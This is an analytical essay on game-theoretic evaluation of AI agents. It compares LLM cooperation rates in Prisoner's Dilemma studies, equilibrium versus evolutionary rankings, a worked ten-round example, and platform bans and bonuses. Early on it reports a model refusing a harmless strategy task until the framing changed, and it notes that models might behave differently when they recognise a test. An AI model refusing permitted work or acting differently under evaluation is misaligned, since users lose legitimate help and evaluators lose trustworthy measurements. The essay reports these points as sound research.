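| Model | Cooperation over ten rounds (Affonso) | Mutual cooperation in a one-round story (Cobben and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69–72% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 18% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 49% |

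The columns measure slightly different things, since Affonso counts individual moves against various opponents and Cobben and colleagues count cases in which two copies of a model both cooperate. But Google's models look much more cooperative than OpenAI's small models in one study and much less so in the other, so neither column shows how cooperative these models are in general. Gemini 3 Pro's results are consistent, because it always defected in last rounds and a single round is also a last round. For GPT-5 Nano, the difference is more likely due to the story in Cobben and colleagues' prompts, since Affonso's prompts gave only abstract options and points.

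A small change to the story can even determine whether a model will play. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for academic scientists who could hide their findings from a colleague, but the refusals stopped when Willis and colleagues moved the same situation to commercial engineering. Models might also behave differently if they recognise a test. Cobben and colleagues had another model look for signs of such recognition in the written reasoning of ten models and found them in only 0.34% of samples, although this check can't catch a model that recognises the test without writing it down.

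How to interpret a result also depends on what the model is trying to achieve. The number in a prompt is a payoff in the game theorist's sense only if the model prefers higher numbers. Payne and Alloui-Cros told their models to maximise their total score, so cooperating 95.7% of the time in very short matches was probably a mistake by that standard. In the story about autonomous weapons, a model may be choosing what is best for the minister, for both countries or for the world. Its choices in the No Conflict scenarios can't show which, because the same outcome is best for everyone. The same problem arises with human players who care about fairness.

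The problem is most serious for tests that compare moves with a right answer, since a move that looks like an error may be the best way to pursue a different goal. It is less serious for tests that only describe behavior, since they can record that Claude cooperates in the last round without explaining why. In a population experiment, the models don't have to want the payoffs, because the experimenter's rule multiplies the high scorers whatever their goals, just as natural selection does with animals. It matters instead whether the people who choose real agents reward the same things as the payoff table.

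## Arguments for each framing in evaluating AI agents

Someone with a table of results for several AI agents can look for the agents that play closest to equilibrium, or for the ones most likely to survive as people copy winners and drop losers. These can be different agents. There are good arguments for each approach, but most of them support a narrower conclusion than their proponents want.

### The case for prescription

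One argument for the prescriptive framing is that an agent will eventually meet opponents its developer couldn't test it against. In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game against every possible opponent, so people who make this argument conclude that we should judge an agent by how close it comes to that guarantee. The guarantee doesn't extend to other games, and many of the jobs people give to AI agents, such as negotiating a contract, are not zero-sum. In those games a player can still work out the most she can be sure of getting, but it may be so little that she would rather take a risk.

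Another argument is that evaluators need to compare results over time. If a standard shifts whenever a new agent enters, a higher score this year may not mean a better agent. The equilibrium of a game depends only on its strategies and payoffs, so distance from equilibrium should mean the same thing every year. This works for Kuhn poker, where a computer can solve the whole game. For larger games, evaluators usually calculate the equilibrium of a table of existing agents, which can change when someone adds an agent. A fixed standard can also stop being useful. For example, the easier games in *GENSTRAT* stopped being useful once the best models all played them well.

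The last argument is that a designer needs advice, because she has to choose how to build the one agent she controls, and a description of how a population evolves doesn't tell her how. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, similarly distinguish an emergence problem from a design problem. The emergence problem is how cooperation arises among selfish agents that all learn in the same way. The design problem is how to build one agent that can cooperate with others that may work quite differently, without letting selfish ones exploit it.

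The premises are true, but they don't lead to Nash equilibrium. As Kadane and Larkey argued, a designer who can predict the other agents should choose the best response to her prediction. The designer therefore needs an answer to a prescriptive question, and that answer may depend heavily on a good description of the other agents.

### The case for description

Supporters of the descriptive framing can argue that an evolutionary ranking should predict which agents will last after release. Developers and users copy, update and drop agents according to their results, and evolutionary models describe what happens when people copy success. Fudenberg and Levine (2007) lend this some support in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*. They note that models in which people learn from one another which technology, crop or brand is best typically produce behaviour that resembles the replicator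 equation.

The weak point is α-Rank's assumption that each new agent is drawn at random from a fixed list. Companies usually design their new versions, often with the current leader in mind. People also choose agents for their price, or because their employer has already paid for one.

The second argument is practical. An evaluator often has to publish a single ranking, and α-Rank quickly produces exactly one for a given payoff table and settings, whereas a Nash equilibrium may be slow to compute and may not be unique. This is convenient, but an arbitrary ranking can also be unique and quick to compute. Uniqueness supports a forecast only if the assumptions that produce it are true.

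The third argument is that learning may never reach equilibrium, so equilibrium is a poor guide to what agents will do. This is a good objection to using equilibrium as a forecast, but it doesn't affect the minimax guarantee, which protects a player whether or not the others reach equilibrium. It also doesn't show that some other forecast is right.

Fudenberg and Levine regard description and prediction as the central aims of game theory, but they also think the descriptive and prescriptive framings can help each other. People's ways of learning have developed over a long time, so rules that would be good advice may also describe what people do. Fudenberg and Levine say this helped their own research, because a standard for how well a learning rule ought to perform suggested to them that a smoothed version of fictitious play would predict behaviour better than the exact version. We can't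 assume that rules that would be good advice also describe what AI agents do, since many of these agents have been in use for only a few months.

### Ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

The answers can differ greatly, as a small example shows. Suppose developers can choose among three programs for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma: Always Defect, Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat. In each round, both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

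Two copies of Always Defect get 1 in every round, or 10 each. Against Always Cooperate, Always Defect gets 5 every time, for a total of 50, and its opponent gets nothing. Against Tit for Tat it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, which makes 14, while Tit for Tat gets 0 and then nine points. Any pairing of the other two programs cooperates throughout, for 30 each. The row player's totals are:

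| | against Always Defect | against Always Cooperate | against Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 10 | 50 | 14 |
| Always Cooperate | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Tit for Tat | 9 | 30 | 30 |

Mutual Always Defect is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets 0 or 9 instead of 10. Mutual Tit for Tat is also an equilibrium, because switching to Always Defect would reduce a player's total from 30 to 14 and switching to Always Cooperate would leave it at 30. No other pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. A developer therefore can't choose between the two programs using the equilibrium concept alone.

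The tie between 30 and 30 matters in the response graph because a switch that leaves a player's total unchanged also gets an arrow. From mutual Tit for Tat, one player can move to Always Cooperate without changing his total. The other can then move to Always Defect and raise her total from 30 to 50. The exploited player now gets 0 and can raise that to 10 by switching to Always Defect. No arrow leaves mutual Always Defect, and a path of arrows leads to it from every other profile, so it is the only sink component. With strong selection, α-Rank gives it a score of essentially 1.

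The replicator equation can give the opposite answer. Suppose first that nobody uses Always Cooperate, and let t be the share of Tit for Tat. Always Defect then earns 10(1 − t) + 14t = 10 + 4t on average, and Tit for Tat earns 9(1 − t) + 30t = 9 + 21t. Tit for Tat earns more when t is greater than 1/17, or about 6%, so above that share it keeps growing until Always Defect has gone.

Adding Always Cooperate makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. Write d, c and t for the shares of the three programs, in the order of the table, and let g = 16t − d − 2c. By the replicator equation, g changes at the rate

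g × (10d + 30c + 30t − the average payoff),

so it never changes sign. If g is positive at the start, Always Defect eventually dies out, and if g is negative, Always Defect takes over. From equal thirds g is positive. Defectors at first do well by exploiting the cooperators and grow to about 40% of the population, but as they run out of victims Tit for Tat overtakes them. The population ends up with about 84% Tit for Tat and 16% Always Cooperate, and everyone earns 30.

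Two descriptive methods give different results for the same table. The replicator equation lets Tit for Tat players meet one another while they are still a minority, and it has no random drift. Once the defectors have gone, Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate earn the same, so chance can slowly change their shares in a real population. If Always Cooperate's share drifts above four-ninths, a few new defectors will earn more than 30 and spread. Tit for Tat then drives them out again unless Always Cooperate's share had passed eight-ninths, in which case the defectors take over.

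### Finite populations

In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (2005), Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak studied Always Defect, Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate in finite populations with mutation. The populations cycled through the strategies in that order. Always Defect was the only strict equilibrium, yet the long-run average could be concentrated entirely on Tit for Tat.

García and Traulsen point out that in this model Tit for Tat loses a small amount of payoff for being more complicated. In our table, a penalty of half a point per match would make Always Cooperate do strictly better than Tit for Tat against a Tit for Tat opponent, so mutual Tit for Tat would not be an equilibrium. A population in this model can therefore spend most of its time playing a program that is not part of any pure equilibrium.

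We can see how this happens by calculating long-run shares for the ten-round game without the extra cost. Suppose that the population changes by the Moran process that Willis and colleagues used, in which a player's chance of being copied is proportional to her payoff, and that mutations are as rare as in α-Rank. The shares of time are then:

| Population | Always Defect | Always Cooperate | Tit for Tat |
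|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 7% | 68% |
| 100 | 19% | 2% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 0.1% | 43% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

With 100 players, a single Tit for Tat mutant takes over a population of defectors about 4% of the time. An Always Cooperate mutant takes over a population of Tit for Tat 1% of the time, because it has no advantage and can spread only by chance. A defector takes over a population of unconditional cooperators 41% of the time. On average, it takes about 200 mutations to displace Tit for Tat, 48 to displace Always Defect and 5 to displace Always Cooperate, which is why Tit for Tat has the largest share.

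With 1,000 players, about 60 must use Tit for Tat before it earns more than Always Defect. A single Tit for Tat mutant rarely gets that far by luck, so its chance of taking over is only 0.07%, less than the 0.1% chance of losing a Tit for Tat population to drift. The barrier grows with the population, and with 10,000 players it is practically impossible to cross.

A well-known result that seems to contradict this doesn't cover our population of 1,000, because payoffs there completely determine who gets copied. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that, when payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction and the population is large, selection favours a lone Tit for Tat player among defectors if the replicator threshold is below one-third. Our threshold of 1/17 is well below that. "Favours" here means that the mutant is more likely to take over than one with no advantage or disadvantage.

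### The choices that reverse the answer

The way players copy one another matters as much as the number of players. With the same payoffs, the same 100 players and equally rare mutations, switching to the Fermi rule from α-Rank with α = 1 cuts Tit for Tat's share from 80% to 29% and raises Always Defect's to 70%. Tit for Tat does even worse in the one-population version of α-Rank, which counts only the match between a mutant and a resident. In that match, Tit for Tat gets 9 points and Always Defect gets 14. Always Defect receives nearly all of the score because this version leaves out the 30 points that two Tit for Tat players each earn when they meet.

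The mutation rate can also reverse the result. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) simulated 100 players in a repeated game where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.7 and raises the other player's by 1. Each player used one of three strategies: always defect, always cooperate, or a generous version of Tit for Tat that forgives one defection in ten. When fewer than about 0.4% of strategy updates were random, players almost always defected. When between about 2.5% and 6% were random, most players used generous Tit for Tat and the cooperation rate was about 90%.

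Tkadlec and colleagues give two reasons for this. Frequent mutations keep introducing generous players into a population of defectors, and these players sometimes become numerous enough to do well. The mutations also keep introducing a few defectors into a cooperative population. This helps cooperation because defectors exploit Always Cooperate more than generous Tit for Tat, which stops unconditional cooperators from spreading by drift.

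α-Rank assumes that mutations are very rare, which makes the calculation much faster, but Tkadlec and colleagues cite experiments in which people try new strategies far too often for this assumption to hold. Nobody has shown how often developers try new strategies, but new AI models appear every few weeks, and it would be surprising if one always took over the whole market before the next arrived.

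Mistakes also speed up the shift from Tit for Tat to defection, which happens by slow drift in the error-free game. If a Tit for Tat player defects by accident, her Tit for Tat partner retaliates and the two can get stuck in a long feud. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* explains that Always Cooperate avoids such feuds, so it can easily invade a population of Tit for Tat, and defectors then quickly invade in turn.

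Finally, the answer depends on which programs are in the table. Two of our three programs are willing to cooperate, so two-thirds of the population would be willing to cooperate even if payoffs had no effect. García and Traulsen criticize the model with the complexity cost for this reason, saying the model gives cooperation an unfair advantage. They recommend including every strategy of the same complexity. When they added the missing strategies that respond to an opponent's last move, cooperation fell noticeably but still evolved.

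Their remedy would miss a problem peculiar to our game, in which both players know when it will end. Suppose we add a program that plays Tit for Tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth. Against Tit for Tat it gets 27 + 5 = 32, so mutual Tit for Tat is no longer an equilibrium. A program that starts defecting in round nine would then do better against the new one, and so on. This objection weakens the equilibrium analysis as much as the evolutionary one, since both relied on a table that omitted these programs.

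The statement "Always Defect survives" is neither true nor false until we specify the population size, copying rule and mutation rate. A published evolutionary ranking should therefore state these settings and show what happens under other reasonable ones.

### Survival and merit

If an evaluator knows the process and it leads to Always Defect, then Always Defect is the correct forecast. It would still be wrong to call it the best program, because two copies of it get 10 each while two copies of Tit for Tat get 30 each. A population can move from a profitable arrangement to a much worse one through a series of takeovers, none of which looks like a mistake to the people who make it.

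The same error can occur in ordinary leaderboards. If each program plays all three, including a copy of itself, Always Defect averages 24.7 points, Tit for Tat 23 and Always Cooperate 20. Always Defect comes first only because it can exploit Always Cooperate. Without Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat averages 19.5 and Always Defect 12.

Equilibrium doesn't measure merit either. Mutual Always Defect and mutual Tit for Tat are both equilibria, and to prefer the second we have to decide that payoffs of 30 each are better than 10 each.

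### Choosing an agent as a move in a game

So far the table has described matches between programs, but people choose the programs, and their choices form a game of their own. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, analyse this game. In their main example, two companies send AI agents to bargain over a contract. Each picks an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second company can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices. Better models increase the total gains from the deal. The tool increases them too, but it also gives the second company a larger share. After costs, the payoffs are as follows, with the first company's listed first:

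| Second company's choice | First company: expensive | First company: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive, no tool | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Cheap, no tool | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Expensive, tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Cheap, tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Whatever the other company does, the first does better with the cheap model, and the second does better with the cheap model and the tool. They end up with 3.90 each. Both would have earned more with expensive models and no tool, though the first would have gained only 0.01. The numbers come from formulas that Madmon and Tennenholtz chose for illustration, but the structure of the game is plausible enough.

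Madmon and Tennenholtz use Nash equilibrium descriptively, calling it their "benchmark prediction" for how rational companies will choose. The choice of framing makes no difference here, because the equilibrium is also the only sink component, the replicator equation leads to it, and an adviser to either company would recommend it without predicting the other's choice.

The descriptive and prescriptive framings differ in the second example, where two companies must choose a format for their agents' messages. If both use ordinary language, the first company gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both use a structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If the formats differ, each loses 2. Each shared format is an equilibrium. Two companies that have never dealt with each other can't deduce which to use, but two that already share a format will probably keep it.

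A mediator, such as the platform that hosts the agents, could get both companies to use ordinary language by promising the first company a bonus worth 6 if it does so and the second doesn't. Ordinary language is then the first company's better choice whatever the second does. The second company can work this out and will use ordinary language too, so the platform never has to pay. This assumes the eductive reading, in which the companies think the game through before they choose. If they already share the structured format and adjust only by trial and error, the first company will switch to collect the bonus, and the platform will keep paying until the second company follows.

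The same approach suggests that banning the most trusting program would protect cooperation in the ten-round dilemma. Madmon and Tennenholtz consider platforms that ban certain agents or tools. If a platform banned Always Cooperate, mutual Tit for Tat would become a strict equilibrium and a second sink component, because players could no longer take the first step towards defection, a switch to Always Cooperate that leaves their payoff unchanged. The ban would not stop anyone from writing a program that defects in the last round.

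Bans and bonuses need someone with the power to impose them. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a commercial platform may control the tools and prices its agents face, but open-source systems often have no such authority. A ban can also leave somebody worse off. In the contract example, forbidding the tool raises the companies' combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47 but lowers the second company's payoff from 3.90 to 3.85.

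The right framing for this level depends on who is choosing. Fudenberg and Levine explain that two players who meet repeatedly may try to influence each other, so the natural benchmark is an equilibrium of the repeated game. In a large population where people meet at random, players can ignore this influence. A few large developers who watch one another closely are like the repeated players, while thousands of small firms that copy whatever worked for others are like the large population.

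Shoham and colleagues give an example of such influence. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down strictly dominates Up. If the row player always plays Down, the column player learns to play Left, and the payoffs are 2 for the row player and 1 for the column player. If the row player keeps playing Up, the column player learns to play Right, and the payoffs are 3 and 2. A large developer might likewise gain by keeping an agent that looks worse in every comparison, because rivals would adapt to it. A population model that removes dominated strategies would wrongly predict that the developer will drop the agent.

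### Which framing for which task

Someone who has to certify an agent against an adversary needs the prescriptive framing. The adversary will look for the agent's worst weakness, however rare such adversaries are in the current population. In a two-player zero-sum game, the right measure is exploitability. In the ten-round dilemma, we can only compare the lowest score each program can get against the three in the table, which is 10 for Always Defect, 9 for Tit for Tat and 0 for Always Cooperate. Always Defect does best by that test alone, but Tit for Tat's guaranteed score is only one point lower, and it can earn 30.

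Forecasting which agents will dominate a market requires a descriptive model, with a copying rule and a rate of new entry estimated from how people have switched agents. Nash equilibrium can serve as a forecast when the market has had time to settle, but even then it may be hard to confirm. Fudenberg and Levine point out that outside the laboratory, a change in behaviour may mean either that players are out of equilibrium or that their payoffs have changed.

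To choose an agent for deployment, we need both a forecast of its opponents and a rule for responding to that forecast. A company that expects to meet only Tit for Tat and Always Defect should use Tit for Tat if it thinks that more than 1/17 of its opponents will. The replicator equation gives the same threshold because the calculation is the same, with population shares in place of the company's beliefs. But against equal thirds of the three programs, Always Defect earns the most at first, even though it eventually dies out from that starting point under the replicator equation. A company that can change its agent every week might reasonably start with Always Defect, while one that has to commit for years should probably choose Tit for Tat.

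Powers and Shoham proposed a three-part standard for learning algorithms that covers expected opponents, all other opponents and copies of the same program. It is a sensible compromise for a company that isn't sure of its forecast of opponents. If we allow a shortfall of one point and choose Always Defect and Tit for Tat as the expected opponents, Tit for Tat passes all three parts. Always Defect fails because it gets 14 against Tit for Tat, where 30 was possible. If the company also expects to meet Always Cooperate, Tit for Tat fails too, since it gets 30 where Always Defect would get 50. Whether a company should want an agent that takes those extra 20 points is both a strategic and a moral question.

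Neither framing measures how good an outcome is for everyone together. Mutual Tit for Tat is better for both players than mutual Always Defect, since each gets 30 instead of 10. But to call a ban on the price tool an improvement, we have to add up the two companies' payoffs and accept that one company's gain outweighs the other's loss. No solution concept supplies that ethical judgement. We also have to decide whose payoffs to include. If the two programs set prices for rival shops, the outcome labelled cooperation in the table may be a cartel, and the table leaves out the customers who pay for it.
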